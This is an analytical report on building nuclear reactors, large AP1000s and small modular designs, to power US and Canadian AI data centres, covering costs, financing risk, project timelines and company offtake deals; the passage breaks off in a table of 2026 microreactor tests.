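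The build order would make learning harder because crews and suppliers would have to work with two designs in a programme of only eight reactors. Lee (2026), in *Korea, US unveil 3 investments in energy projects*, reports that two AP1000s would come first, then two APR1400s and two more AP1000s, and finally the last two AP1000s. The NRC certified the APR1400 in 2019, but nobody has built one in the United States. Westinghouse would also have to waive part of the settlement that ended its legal dispute with the Korean companies over the technology. Cameco values what Westinghouse would receive in return at about $2 billion for each APR1400.

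President Trump presented the eight reactors as already part of the investment package. South Korea's industry minister, Kim Jung-kwan, said the framework sets only broad terms. Decisions on individual projects would follow once the two sides had settled the sites and schedules, reviewed the commercial case and completed parliamentary procedures. Kim's description fits the facts better, since the Pittsburgh Post-Gazette's *Korean government is negotiating to fund Westinghouse nuclear plants in the U.S* (2026) also calls the framework non-binding and the Department of Commerce has not specified any sites. Cameco expects the sites to be on federal land.

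South Korea could advance up to $10 billion by the end of 2026, mainly for parts with long lead times, if it obtains the necessary legal approvals. That would be enough to order major components for several reactors, and would be better evidence of commitment than anything the two governments have signed so far.

These promises overlap heavily. The Department of Commerce counts the eight reactors towards the ten that should be under construction by 2030, and the component loans serve the same aim. The AP1000s in the Korean plan are also the kind of Westinghouse reactor that the $80 billion partnership is meant to build. The announcements add up to about 25 reactors, but they may cover no more than about ten separate ones.

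The same Korean package includes a gas plant that would supply data centres much sooner than the reactors. According to the U.S. Department of Commerce's *Korea and the United States Announce Historic Strategic Investment Projects* (2026), the 6,472 MW plant in Encinal, Texas, would power data centres built next to it. Lee reports that the first 1,952 MW should start in 2029 and the rest by 2032. The plant would cost $22.3 billion, or about $3,400 per kW, which is a third of the reactors' budget per kW, though its customers would also have to pay for large amounts of gas.

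### Projects with a site

The two unfinished AP1000s at V.C. Summer in South Carolina are the most advanced project. Their owner, Santee Cooper, signed a memorandum of understanding with Brookfield in December 2025. Santee Cooper would receive $2.7 billion in cash if Brookfield decided to build, and would own about 25% of the finished plant. In May 2026 Brookfield and The Nuclear Company, a developer that has yet to build a reactor, announced a joint company to manage the work, according to World Nuclear News' *The Nuclear Company proposes 6.6 GW Kentucky project* (2026).

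Thomas (2025), in *Details emerge on proposed $2.7B sale of shuttered SC nuclear plant*, reported that the decision would take 18 to 24 months, which meant the second half of 2027. Santee Cooper's target is now the first quarter of 2028, when construction could begin. The project also needs its licences back, because its former operator gave them up after abandoning construction.

Vogtle is a rough guide to how long it could take to finish V.C. Summer. Both projects had got as far as installing a reactor vessel when Westinghouse went bankrupt in March 2017. Vogtle 3 took another six years and four months, and Vogtle 4 just over seven years. If work at V.C. Summer resumed in early 2028 and went at the same pace, its reactors would start in mid-2034 and 2035. The work could go faster because the design is now finished, or slower because the original crews are gone and inspectors will have to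 check equipment and concrete that have stood unused for a decade.

In October 2026 The Nuclear Company (2026) proposed a campus called Prosperity One on the Ohio River in Lewis County, Kentucky, with two AP1000 reactors at first and up to six eventually. All six would supply 6.6 GW, more than any US nuclear plant today. The company controls the site and wants to begin construction in 2028, but it has not named a buyer for the power or a source of finance. It still has to investigate the ground and prepare a licence application. If the NRC took its full 18 months to review the application, the company would have to apply by the middle of 2027 to start nuclear construction before the end of 2028. That is about eight months after the announcement, less than the year usually spent collecting weather records for an application.

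Fermi America, co-founded by the former energy secretary Rick Perry, plans four AP1000 reactors and a large amount of gas power for a data centre campus near Amarillo, Texas. It began filing its licence application in June 2025 and does not yet appear on the NRC's list of licence holders. In December 2025 its first prospective tenant withdrew from an agreement to advance up to $150 million for construction.

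| Proposal | Reactors | Firmest step so far | Next date |
|---|---|---|---|
| Federal component loans | Up to 10 AP1000s | Conditional commitment | – |
| Korean framework | 6 AP1000s, 2 APR1400s | Non-binding framework | $10 billion advance by end of 2026 |
| V.C. Summer, South Carolina | 2 AP1000s | Memorandum of understanding | Investment decision in early 2028 |
| W.S. Lee, South Carolina | Up to 2 AP1000s | Licences | Possible operation in 2037 |
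| Prosperity One, Kentucky | Up to 6 AP1000s | Control of the site | Construction start in 2028 |
| Fermi America, Texas | 4 AP1000s | Licence application | – |

Apart from the Texas campus, none of these proposals has a named data centre company that has agreed to buy the electricity. Technology companies have signed 20-year contracts for uprates and restarts, so the most likely explanation is that they do not want to pay for reactors whose price and opening date nobody can guarantee.

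### Who would pay for an overrun

If two AP1000s budgeted at $22 billion went 50% over budget, someone would have to cover the extra $11 billion. Vogtle went 150% over budget. Morgan Lewis' *The Nuclear Industry at a Turning Point* (2026) calls investors' hesitation over construction risk a primary hurdle for new reactors, and each party that could take on that risk has a good reason to refuse.

Westinghouse went bankrupt partly because its contracts for Vogtle and V.C. Summer were mostly fixed-price. It now offers a fixed price only for long-lead components, so buyers would still bear the risk of labour costs, rework and delays on site, which caused most of Vogtle's overrun.

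Electricity customers have traditionally covered cost overruns, but those in Georgia and South Carolina have already paid for one round through their bills. Brookfield's proposal for V.C. Summer does not need money from customers, according to ANS's *Santee Cooper opts to reboot Summer reactor project*. However, Santee Cooper's share of the finished plant could change with the final cost, and if an overrun reduced that share, its customers would get less of the output.

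Under a normal power purchase agreement (PPA), the plant's owner pays for any construction cost overrun. At $10,000 per kW and seven years of construction, the next AP1000 would have to earn about $161 per MWh. If the construction cost rose by half, the plant would need $227, and an owner that had sold its output at $161 would lose money on every MWh. The buyer could agree to a price that rises with the construction cost, but it would then take on the risk of a construction project it does not control, for power that arrives in the late 2030s.

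Governments can carry more risk than companies, but a federal loan must be repaid even if the plant goes over budget, so taxpayers absorb an overrun only if the borrower defaults. The Korean framework goes further with a $20 billion reserve, which would cover a 20% overrun. Vogtle's construction cost rose by 23% after 2018, when the plant had already been under construction for five years. The two governments have not announced who would pay if the reserve ran out.

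Utilities also have a reason to let someone else build first. Spangler and colleagues project that the next pair of AP1000s will cost almost $5 billion more than the pair after it, partly because the second owner can use what the first learned. The component loans do little to offset this difference, because they are open to up to five projects on the same terms. A utility that holds a licence and has signed a letter of intent can therefore still be better off waiting, which is roughly what Duke is doing at W.S. Lee.

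## Why small reactors might cost less, or more

A utility that will not risk $11 billion on one AP1000 might risk a few billion on a 300 MW small modular reactor (SMR). But the SMR can still cost more per kW, because large plants make better use of their equipment and staff. Factory production could reduce that cost, since a factory would build more reactors if they were small and have more chances to improve.

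### Size against numbers

Large equipment usually costs less for each unit of capacity. A tank twice as wide and twice as tall needs about four times as much steel but holds eight times as much. A plant also needs a control room and a licence whatever its size. Engineers often approximate the effect by assuming that total cost rises with capacity to the power 0.6, so the cost per kW changes with the remaining power of 0.4:

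small reactor's cost per kW ÷ large reactor's = (large capacity ÷ small capacity)^0.4

By this formula, a 300 MW reactor would cost about 1.7 times as much per kW as an 1,100 MW reactor (3.67^0.4). If the large reactor cost $10,000 per kW, the small one would cost $16,800 per kW. In total, the small reactor would cost about $5 billion and the large one $11 billion.

Series production works in the other direction. If each doubling of the number built cuts the cost by 10%, the cost of unit *n* is *n*^−0.152 times that of the first. The small reactor catches up when 1.68 × *n*^−0.152 = 1, which takes about 30 units, or 9 GW. The answer depends heavily on both assumptions:

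| Cost exponent | First small reactor's cost per kW | Units needed at 5% learning | At 10% | At 15% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1.9 times the large one's | 6,500 | 72 | 16 |
| 0.6 | 1.7 times | 1,100 | 31 | 9 |
| 0.7 | 1.5 times | 190 | 13 | 5 |
| 0.8 | 1.3 times | 34 | 6 | 3 |

This comparison favours small reactors because it holds the large reactor's cost constant, although large reactors can also get cheaper with repetition. If each doubling of the number built cuts the cost of either kind by 10%, and companies build the same total capacity of each, small reactors stay 38% more expensive per kW, however much companies build. Dividing the same capacity into smaller units adds fewer than two doublings, which save 18%, not enough to cancel a 68% cost penalty. For the gap to close, each doubling would have to cut the cost of both kinds by 24%.

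A more detailed estimate is similar. Araiinejad and Nair (2026), in *Nuclear fusion for AI*, cite a 2024 MIT report in which electricity from a 300 MW water-cooled reactor costs about 45% more than that from an AP1000 built after many other AP1000s.

Small reactors therefore make economic sense only if their costs fall faster with experience than those of large reactors. At learning rates of 15% for small reactors and 5% for large ones, their costs would be equal after about 14 small reactors, or 4.2 GW, had been built.

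*Opportunities and Challenges of Nuclear-powered AI Data Centers* (University of Cambridge, 2026) argues that small reactors could cost less than large ones. Doubling output cuts labour costs by 15 to 20% in other industries, but by less than 5% in nuclear construction, where designs keep changing and long gaps separate projects. Up to 60% of the work on site could move to factories. According to the article, small reactors built by ordinary methods would cost at least as much per kW as large ones. With a standard design, factory production and orders for about 20 units, it expects even early ones to undercut the next large AP1000 reactor.

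Those learning rates apply only to labour. If labour is two thirds of a reactor's cost and nothing else gets cheaper, a 15 to 20% saving on labour cuts the total by only 10 to 13%. Large reactors also use factory-built modules, and late, faulty modules for the AP1000 delayed construction at Vogtle. More than 70 small designs are also competing for orders, and experience building one helps only a little with another.

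### The other claimed advantages

A shorter build saves interest. At 8% interest, an overnight cost (the cost before interest) of $10,000 per kW grows to about $11,300 over four years and $12,700 over seven. If a small reactor took four years to build and a large one seven, the small reactor's cost penalty would fall from 68% to 49%. Nobody has yet shown that four years is realistic in North America. Ontario Power Generation (OPG), a utility owned by the province, is building its first BWRX-300, a 300 MW boiling water reactor designed by GE Vernova Hitachi. OPG planned five and a half years from construction licence to operation and now expects to take longer. China's first CAP1400, a much larger reactor, reached the grid in 5.4 years.

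OPG budgeted about a quarter as much for its first unit at Darlington as a pair of AP1000s would cost, but the risk was still too great for the utility to carry alone. Two government agencies agreed to invest C$3 billion in the four-reactor project, according to World Nuclear News' *OPG secures government equity financing for SMR project*. An owner can stop after one small reactor, but would then have paid for the most expensive unit and for roads and tunnels meant to serve several reactors.

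Simpler safety systems could make small reactors cheaper. Water circulates through the BWRX-300 without pumps, so there is less to buy and maintain. A smaller core also contains less radioactive material. NuScale, another US designer, persuaded the NRC that the emergency planning zone around its plant could end at the site boundary, which makes it easier to put a data centre nearby. However, US rules set the number of guards per reactor, so several small reactors could need more guards than one large reactor. Some small designs replace water with gas, molten metal or salt, and many of these need expensive fuel. The Cambridge article puts the cost of the coated-particle fuel that several of them use at ten times that of ordinary fuel, because manufacturers have made it only at laboratory scale.

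Developers add AI computing in blocks of 100 to 200 MW, which a 300 MW reactor such as the BWRX-300 matches better than an AP1000 does. But the largest campuses need well over 1 GW. Colossus 2 would need five to seven BWRX-300s, and one or two AP1000s would suit a campus of that size as well.

### The NuScale project in Idaho

The most advanced US plan for a small reactor plant ended before construction. Utah Associated Municipal Power Systems (UAMPS), which supplies 50 mostly municipal utilities in the western states, wanted to build NuScale reactors at a federal laboratory near Idaho Falls. According to Nuclear News' *UAMPS downsizes NuScale SMR plans* (2021), the plan began in 2015 with twelve 50 MW modules, grew to twelve of 60 MW, and shrank in 2021 to six of 77 MW, for a total of 462 MW. Raising the output of each module spread its cost over more electricity, so the designers were relying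 on economies of scale even for a small reactor.

Schlissel (2023) compared the estimates in *Eye-popping new cost estimates released for NuScale small modular reactor*. He was then director of resource planning analysis at the Institute for Energy Economics and Financial Analysis (IEEFA), which was a critic of the project, but the figures came from NuScale and UAMPS.

| Estimate for 462 MW | Total cost | Cost per kW | Target price per MWh |
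|---|---|---|---|
| 2021 | $5.3 billion | $11,500 | $58 |
| January 2023 | $9.3 billion | $20,100 | $89 |

The $9.3 billion included financing, according to *NuScale Power Ends Small Modular Reactor (SMR) Project* (2023), an advisory from NRECA, the association of rural electric cooperatives. The fair comparison is therefore with Vogtle's cost including financing, which was $15,700 per kW, or about $18,500 in 2024 dollars. On that basis, the small plant looked more expensive per kW than Vogtle even before construction began.

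NuScale blamed inflation for the 75% increase in estimated cost, World Nuclear News reported in *Further cost refinements announced for first US SMR plant*. The price of steel plate had risen by 54% in two years and that of carbon steel piping by 106%. Those rises explain only part of the increase. If materials were a third of the cost and all of them had risen as much as steel plate or piping, the total would have gone up by 18 to 35%. Interest rates had also risen by about two percentage points. The new estimate was much more detailed than the old one, so it probably included work left out of the earlier figure.

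Subsidies shielded customers from some of the increase. The project was expected to receive more than $4 billion in federal support, including up to $1.4 billion from the Department of Energy and a new tax credit worth about $30 per MWh. Without the tax credit, the target price would have been about $119 per MWh instead of $89. The $89 was in 2022 dollars, and Schlissel calculated that 2% annual inflation would raise it to $102 by 2030.

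The utilities could leave the project or reduce their share at set points in the contract. Opponents of the project calculated in their *UAMPS Offramp Fact Sheet* (2021) that subscriptions fell from about 230 MW to 98 MW during 2020. After the price rise, 26 of the remaining 27 participants voted to continue, but NuScale needed buyers for 80% of the output, about 370 MW, by February 2024. The Bond Buyer's *Utah yanks nuclear project amid faltering support from cities* reported that only 26%, about 120 MW, had buyers.

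UAMPS and NuScale cancelled the project on 8 November 2023, saying it was unlikely to attract enough subscribers (World Nuclear News' *Idaho SMR project terminated*). In a later presentation, UAMPS (2024) said its members had wanted outside utilities to share the development and construction costs, and listed the construction risk of a first-of-a-kind plant among the project's challenges.

The cancellation is good evidence that early estimates for small reactors can be far too low. It is weaker evidence about demand today, because the customers were towns with cheaper alternatives. A technology company that pays $70 to $80 for existing nuclear output might accept $89, but it would be less likely to accept a price that had risen by half in two years and could rise again once construction began.

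### What Ontario expected to pay at Darlington

In May 2025 Ontario approved C$20.9 billion for four BWRX-300s at Darlington, beside an existing nuclear plant. World Nuclear News' *Canada's first SMR project* gives the budget for the first and fourth units and for the works that all four share. The figures for the second and third units follow by subtraction. The last column uses the exchange rate at the time.

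| Part of the project | C$ billion | C$ per kW | US$ per kW |
|---|---|---|---|
| First unit | 6.1 | 20,300 | 14,700 |
| Second and third units, average | 4.55 | 15,200 | 11,000 |
| Fourth unit | 4.1 | 13,700 | 9,900 |
| Shared works, spread over four units | 1.6 | 1,300 | 1,000 |
| **Whole project** | **20.9** | **17,400** | **12,600** |

The budget includes interest, contingency and future inflation, so these are not overnight costs. The average of US$12,600 is almost the same as the $12,700 that Spangler and colleagues' next AP1000 would cost with interest at 8% over seven years. The comparison is rough, because including future inflation raises Darlington's figure and a publicly owned utility's cheaper borrowing lowers it. Still, in these estimates the small reactors cost about as much as the large one, with no sign of a 1.7-fold penalty.

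That result depends on the later units. The fourth was expected to cost 33% less than the first, which implies that the cost per unit falls 18% each time the number of units doubles. The nuclear industry has rarely achieved a rate close to that. Some of the saving is plausible because the first unit's cost includes design work that the others can reuse. But OPG had a mature estimate only for the first unit.

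In November 2026 OPG announced that the first unit would exceed the C$7.7 billion budgeted for it and the shared works, according to World Nuclear News' *OPG set to revise timeline and cost of first SMR unit* (2026). OPG blamed GE Vernova Hitachi's unfinished engineering, which was affecting construction and suppliers. GE Vernova Hitachi replied that there were several connected causes, including inflation. OPG expects to have a new cost estimate by mid-2027. Choosing a smaller reactor did not prevent a mistake also made at Vogtle, where construction began before the design was complete.

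IEEFA's *SMRs* counts three small reactors operating in Russia and China and one under construction in Argentina, all of which have cost significantly more than forecast. Most were single projects, so they are weak evidence of what a long series would cost.

### A reactor for one Texas data centre

The cost of a small reactor also depends on what its owner would otherwise pay for power. *Techno-Economic Boundary Analysis of Small Modular Reactor Cogeneration for Hyperscale Data Center* (Li, She and Zhang, 2026) models a 200 MW data centre in Houston with a BWRX-300 beside it. It uses hourly wholesale prices from 2022 to 2024 to find the cheapest way to run the reactor, selling surplus electricity and buying from the grid when necessary. In one version, the reactor also supplies steam for cooling.

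The main case assumed a reactor costing $7,615 per kW, financing at 6.7% and a federal tax credit worth about $47 million a year:

| Source of power | Yearly cost at 2023 prices | Compared with the grid |
|---|---|---|
| Grid | $75.9 million | – |
| BWRX-300 | $117.5 million | 55% more |
| BWRX-300 with steam-driven cooling | $127.2 million | 68% more |
| Gas plant on site | $55.6 million | 27% less |

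Power from the reactor without steam-driven cooling would cost the same as grid power if the reactor were built for about $5,700 per kW, less than half of Darlington's average. At $14,700 per kW, the budgeted cost of Darlington's first unit, its power would cost 3.6 times as much as grid power. At $2,250 per kW, the designer's long-run target, income from surplus electricity and tax credits would cover almost the whole cost. But that target is below even the $2,400 per kW estimated for China's newest large reactors.

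Electricity prices matter almost as much. In 2024, when Texas power was cheap, grid supply cost $36.5 million and the reactor cost more than four times as much. These comparisons leave out demand charges and connection costs, which would make grid supply more expensive. They also leave out the value of getting power sooner, which is often what a data centre developer cares about most.

A reactor's steam can run an *absorption chiller*, which makes cold water using heat in place of most of the electricity that an ordinary chiller needs. But steam sent to the chiller no longer drives the last part of the turbine, so the plant loses electricity and tax credits. In the model, the chiller supplied a third of the cooling and added $9.7 million to the yearly cost. To break even, it would have had to cost $26 per kW of cooling, while real ones cost $450 to $1,200. On a campus with inefficient electric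 cooling, the break-even price rose to $529, but most new AI data centres are more efficient than that.

The reactor was also too large for the campus. The computers drew only 95 MW on average, so most of the output went to the grid. Supply and demand balanced over the year only when Li and colleagues made the campus two to two and a half times as large.

### Power during refuelling

A campus with one reactor needs another source of power whenever the reactor stops. The BWRX-300's designer specifies refuelling every 12 to 24 months, with outages of 10 to 15 days. Li and colleagues allow 29 days a year for all stoppages and assume the data centre buys grid power on those days.

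Batteries can't cover gaps of this length. A 300 MW campus would use about 100,000 MWh in two weeks, and batteries holding that much would cost $53 billion at the $529 per kWh that Li and colleagues assume. A gas plant is more realistic, and at their price of $1,330 per kW, 300 MW would cost $400 million. The plant would be idle most of the year, but an 8% yearly charge on its construction cost, plus fixed running costs, would add about $15 to the cost of every MWh the campus used, before fuel.

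Several small reactors need less backup capacity during refuelling than one large reactor. A 1,200 MW campus with four small reactors loses only a quarter of its supply when one refuels, and since data centres use 60 to 80% of their capacity on average, modest cuts in computing might cover the gap. A fifth reactor would avoid those cuts by adding 25% more capacity, while a campus with one large reactor would need a second, doubling its capacity.

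Sudden stops are harder, because the campus has no time to prepare. Ordinary operation can also require batteries. The Cambridge article cites measurements of an AI training site whose demand changed by about half its maximum from one minute to the next. Small pressurised water reactors can change their output by up to 10% per minute, and the BWRX-300 is probably slower. Batteries with minutes of storage can smooth these swings and, after a sudden stop, power the campus until generators start.

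The grid can do all of this, but backing up the whole campus takes a connection almost as large as the campus would need without a reactor. An owner can refuel in spring or autumn, when power is most likely to be available over an interruptible connection, but that would not protect the campus if the reactor failed suddenly on a hot afternoon. Leaving the grid altogether also raises a safety problem, because a commercial reactor needs a dependable outside power supply equal to up to 10% of its output. The Cambridge article suggests that batteries and diesel generators could provide this power instead, as they do on nuclear ships, but the owner would have to convince the NRC.

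## Small reactor projects and their dates

No small commercial reactor was running in the United States or Canada at the start of December 2026. Each of the eight leading projects has a site and a design, and three are under construction: Kemmerer in Wyoming, Hermes 2 in Tennessee and Darlington in Ontario. The first date in the table is the earliest that a developer or government sponsor gave for the project, or for the same reactor design if the site later changed.

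| Project | Reactors | MW | Buyer | Construction permit | First date | Latest date |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kemmerer, Wyoming (TerraPower) | 1 Natrium | 345 | PacifiCorp, a utility | March 2026 | 2027 | 2031 |
| Hermes 2, Tennessee (Kairos) | 1, cooled by molten salt | 50 | TVA, on behalf of Google | November 2024 | 2030 | 2030 |
| Long Mott, Texas (Dow and X-energy) | 4 Xe-100s | 320 | Dow's chemical plant | November 2026 | 2027 | Early 2030s |
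| Cascade, Washington (Energy Northwest) | 4 Xe-100s | 320 | Amazon has a right to buy | No application | 2027 | – |
| Darlington unit 1, Ontario (OPG) | 1 BWRX-300 | 300 | Ontario's grid | April 2025 | 2028 | After October 2030 |
| Clinch River, Tennessee (TVA) | 1 BWRX-300 | 300 | TVA's customers | September 2026 | 2032 | Early 2030s |
| Palisades, Michigan (Holtec) | 2 SMR-300s | about 680 | – | Partial application | 2030 | – |
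| Pike County, Ohio (Oklo) | up to 16 Auroras | 1,200 | Meta | None | 2030 | 2030, as of January 2026 |

The US projects that have permits use the older licensing process, in which developers get a construction permit first and an operating licence later. This lets them start sooner, with less of the design finished, but also makes it easier to repeat the mistake made at Vogtle of building from incomplete drawings.

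### TerraPower at Kemmerer

TerraPower is building its first Natrium reactor near a retiring coal plant. Liquid sodium transfers heat from the core to tanks of molten salt. The reactor supports a steady 345 MW, and the stored heat can temporarily raise the plant's output to 500 MW, according to Nuclear News' *TerraPower begins construction on Natrium power plant in Kemmerer* (2026). This flexibility is more useful to a utility with changing demand than to a data centre with a steady load. Construction Owners' *NRC Approves Wyoming Advanced Nuclear Plant* (2026) reports that the electricity will go to PacifiCorp's grid.

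The NRC issued the construction permit on 9 March 2026, two years after TerraPower applied, and construction officially began in April. In September the project lost its lead contractor, Bechtel, which had been TerraPower's partner since 2020. Bechtel had been working under an early phase of the contract. The next phase would have made it responsible for all engineering, purchasing and construction, but the two companies could not agree on terms, according to Meadows (2026) in *Kemmerer Plans For 1,600 Nuclear Plant Workers In Limbo*. Neither company has said publicly which terms they disagreed on. Responsibility for cost overruns was probably one of them, since a contractor takes on much more risk when it accepts the whole job.

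TerraPower says the split will not delay the plant. World Nuclear News' *Bechtel steps away from TerraPower project* (2026) reports that subcontractors are continuing the work while TerraPower looks for a replacement, and that Bechtel will stay to finish a building for testing and loading the sodium. But TerraPower had not named a new lead contractor by mid-October. Kemmerer, a city of 2,400 people, expects more than 1,600 construction workers. Bechtel had been choosing between about seven proposals to house them, and the city no longer knew whether any would go ahead.

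The project's target date had already slipped before Bechtel left. In March it was 2030, according to Enerdata's *US NRC approves construction permit for 345 MW Kemmerer Unit 1 NPP* (2026). When the split became public, Bleizeffer reported in *Lead contractor pulls out of Gates' Natrium nuclear power plant project* (2026) that the company's 2031 in-service date was "intact". Meadows still puts completion at around 2030, which could be consistent with the 2031 date if the plant needs some months of testing.

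The published cost of $4 billion, which works out to $11,600 per kW, looks out of date. GeekWire reported it in 2022, and Meadows gives the same figure four years later, despite high inflation in between. A new contractor will also set its own price.

### Kairos and Google in Tennessee

Hermes 2 is the only project in the table that is under construction and has kept its original date. Kairos Power is building it at Oak Ridge. Molten fluoride salt cools a core of fuel pebbles, each containing thousands of coated uranium particles. The plant should deliver up to 50 MW from 2030, enough for 10,000 to 11,500 of NVIDIA's newest GPUs.

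Google has an agreement with Kairos for up to 500 MW by 2035, and the first reactor to be delivered is Hermes 2. Kairos will own and run the reactor, and TVA has a binding contract to buy its electricity for a grid that serves Google's data centres in Tennessee and Alabama. According to Data Center Frontier, the two companies say this is the first contract by a US utility to buy power from an advanced reactor.

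Kairos builds and tests parts of the system before it needs them. By June 2026 it had made more than 60,000 uranium-free fuel pebbles, which it will use in a test unit holding about 16 tonnes of salt. These tests should expose some problems early, but they can't show how the fuel and salt behave after years of radiation. The other 450 MW depends on how well Hermes 2 works.

### X-energy at Long Mott and Cascade

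X-energy's Xe-100 is an 80 MW reactor cooled by helium. Its fuel pebbles move slowly through the core, so operators can refuel it without shutting it down. That would remove one of the main reasons a data centre beside a reactor needs backup power.

Long Mott, on the Texas coast, would supply electricity and steam to a Dow chemical plant. The NRC issued its construction permit in November 2026, on the 18-month schedule it had set. Several features of the reactor design were new to the agency, including the pebble fuel and refuelling during operation. The NRC took 14 months to review the Clinch River application. These two reviews are good evidence that the agency can now decide on a construction permit within 18 months, although both projects still need operating licences.

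Dow has a permit but has not yet decided to build. According to World Nuclear News' *US issues landmark construction permit for Texas SMR plant* (2026), the company expects to consider a preliminary investment decision in 2027. If its board approves, it expects to begin construction later this decade and start the plant in the early 2030s. Dow wants the design, equipment and materials ready before it commits most of the money. This delays the start but could prevent the kind of expensive rework that Vogtle needed.

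Cascade matters more for data centres but is much further behind. Energy Northwest, a public power agency, plans four Xe-100 reactors near Richland, Washington, with room for eight more. Amazon is paying for early development and has the right to buy power from the first four. But the NRC had received no permit application by 30 November 2026, and the companies had not disclosed a price, a contract length or a delivery date, according to Voltgrid News' *Energy Northwest Cascade SMR* (2026).

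Engineering has begun. World Nuclear News' *X-energy selects Fluor for second Xe-100 project* (2026) reports that Fluor, which also works on Long Mott, will design the reactor part of the plant. Dow expects Long Mott to take six or seven years from application to start-up. If Energy Northwest applied in early 2027 and Cascade took as long, it would open in 2033 or 2034.

Richland was also where X-energy first promised a reactor. In 2020 the U.S. Department of Energy (2020) chose X-energy and TerraPower to build demonstration plants that could operate within seven years. X-energy's *X‑energy awarded $80 Million* named Energy Northwest as its partner and 2027 as the delivery date. X-energy later moved the federally supported project to Dow's site in Texas, so 2027 can be counted as the first date for both Xe-100 plants.

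### The BWRX-300s at Darlington and Clinch River

The BWRX-300 should be the safest choice of the new designs, because it is a smaller version of a familiar reactor type and uses ordinary fuel. Ontario Power Generation (OPG) chose it for Darlington in 2021 and hoped to have the first unit ready as early as 2028. By the time construction began, the target was October 2030. In November 2026 OPG announced that it would miss that date and exceed its budget, according to Daily Durham's *Clarington* (2026).

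Keefer (2026), in *OPG Acknowledges the West's First SMR is Behind Schedule*, infers that construction has caught up with the detailed engineering, which leads to waiting and rework. OPG's statement supports this inference, since OPG attributes the delay to unfinished engineering. Keefer also reports that several senior engineers have left the project and that the designer, GE Vernova Hitachi, has to divide its remaining staff among a growing number of projects. This is a risk for later customers, who benefit from a finished design only if the designer completes it before their own construction starts.

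The next project is TVA's at Clinch River. TVA first proposed small reactors there to the NRC in 2010, long before it chose the BWRX-300, WPLN reports. When TVA applied for a permit in May 2025, it planned to start nuclear construction in late 2028 and finish by the end of 2032, according to Utility Dive. But in its application for a federal grant, TVA had said the money would save two years and make operation possible by 2033, according to the American Nuclear Society's *NRC finishes draft supplemental EIS for Clinch River SMR site* (2025). That implies 2035 without the grant. TVA received $400 million in December 2025, and the American Public Power Association reported a target in the "early 2030s".

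TVA now has a permit but has not announced when construction will start. It is still negotiating with its partners over who will pay, and its interim chief executive, Mike Skaggs, wants to ensure that local customers don't pay for a first-of-a-kind reactor that benefits others, according to World Nuclear News' *First construction permit issued for BWRX-300 SMR in the US* (2026). The problems at Darlington make those negotiations harder and give TVA a good reason to wait, because nobody will have a reliable cost for the first unit before mid-2027.

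### Holtec at Palisades and Oklo in Ohio

Holtec wants to build two SMR-300s, pressurised water reactors of about 340 MW each, beside the old Palisades reactor it is restarting in Michigan. In December 2023 it aimed to have the first running by mid-2030. It has received a $400 million federal grant of the same kind as TVA's, but filed only part of its construction permit application around the start of 2026. By November the NRC had issued three permits for advanced reactors that year, for Kemmerer, Clinch River and then Long Mott (NRC (2026)), so Palisades did not yet have one. Even if Holtec received a permit today and took only the five and a half years OPG originally allowed at Darlington, the first SMR-300 would not start before mid-2032.

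Oklo has the most ambitious plan to supply a data centre company. In January 2026 it and Meta announced a campus of up to 1.2 GW in southern Ohio. The first phase could be running in 2030 and the rest by 2034. Meta can pay for some of the electricity in advance, which would give Oklo money to buy fuel and begin work. Oklo's Aurora is a 75 MW reactor cooled by liquid sodium, so the full campus would need 16 of them.

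Those are the least reliable dates in the table. Oklo has never completed a reactor, and the NRC denied its first licence application in 2022 because the company had not supplied enough safety information. Oklo broke ground on its first Aurora, in Idaho, in September 2025. To reach 1.2 GW by 2034, it would have to go from building its first reactor to building several a year within about five years.

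### How far the dates have slipped

Five of the projects have dates clear enough to compare. The calculation uses 2032 for "early next decade" at Long Mott, and 2033 for Clinch River because TVA has no start date for construction there. It uses 2031 for the opening of Darlington's first unit, although OPG could choose a later date.

| Project | First date | Year of promise | Latest date used | Slip in years |
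|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kemmerer | 2027 | 2020 | 2031 | 4 |
| Long Mott | 2027 | 2020 | 2032 | 5 |
| Darlington unit 1 | 2028 | 2021 | 2031 | 3 |
| Clinch River | 2032 | 2025 | 2033 | 1 |
| Hermes 2 | 2030 | 2024 | 2030 | 0 |
| **Average** | | | | **2.6** |

The average delay is probably too low. None of the reactors is finished, so every date can still slip, and the two shortest delays are for the most recently promised dates. The three dates promised in 2020 and 2021 have slipped by an average of four years. That is a total of 12 years over about 17 project-years, or roughly eight months for every year that passed. Kemmerer, for example, was due to operate in seven years as of 2020 and is still four or five years away.

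This rate should fall once most of the equipment is on site, because the developer will have dealt with licensing, fuel and finance by then. Only Kemmerer, Hermes 2 and Darlington have begun to reach that stage, and Darlington's latest delay came during construction. The date given for a small reactor not yet under construction is therefore best read as the earliest possible one, and a delay of several years is likely.

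### What data centre companies have agreed to buy

Technology companies have attached their names to about 9.5 GW of small reactors, but most of it consists of options and targets.

| Company | Developer | Capacity named (GW) | Target | Commitment so far |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Google | Kairos | 0.5 | 2035 | TVA will buy the first 50 MW |
| Amazon | X-energy | 5 | 2039 | Shares in X-energy; funding to develop the first projects |
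| Meta | TerraPower | 2.8 | 2032–2035 | Funding for two reactors; rights to power from six more |
| Meta | Oklo | 1.2 | 2030–2034 | Advance payment for power |

The 50 MW at Hermes 2 is about 0.5% of the total. Amazon's 5 GW would need more than 60 Xe-100s. Besides Cascade, X-energy has identified only one project towards the 5 GW, a possible 960 MW plant on a former coal site in Indiana. X-energy and the utility American Electric Power agreed in October 2026 to study that plant. In a quarterly report cited by Voltgrid News, X-energy calls both arrangements preliminary and warns that a change in Amazon's priorities could affect them at the same time.

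Early funding of this kind still helps developers of new designs, who need money for engineering and licensing years before a bank would lend to them. A few hundred million dollars is a small part of a technology company's spending, and it secures the company a place in the queue if the design works. But the company can withdraw at little cost if the design fails, so the funding is much weaker evidence of future supply than the contracts for uprates and restarts.

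Some developers plan to start with natural gas and add reactors later. In July 2026 the federal government chose the contractor Amentum to negotiate a lease for a 1 GW data centre at its Savannah River Site in South Carolina, with about 2 GW of generation. The data centre would run on natural gas first and move to nuclear power later, according to Data Center Frontier, but the announcement didn't name a reactor or a tenant. Blue Energy plans a similar project in Texas and filed the first part of its application for a BWRX-300 in September. Once the gas plant is running and paid for, the reactor has to compete with the cost of gas alone, so it may never be built.

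### The microreactor tests of June and July 2026

Four start-ups brought small test reactors to *criticality* within a month, under a Department of Energy programme that aimed for three by 4 July.

| Company | Reactor | Site | Date | Next step |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Antares | Mark-0 | Idaho National Laboratory | 4 June | Reactors that produce electricity, 2027 or later |
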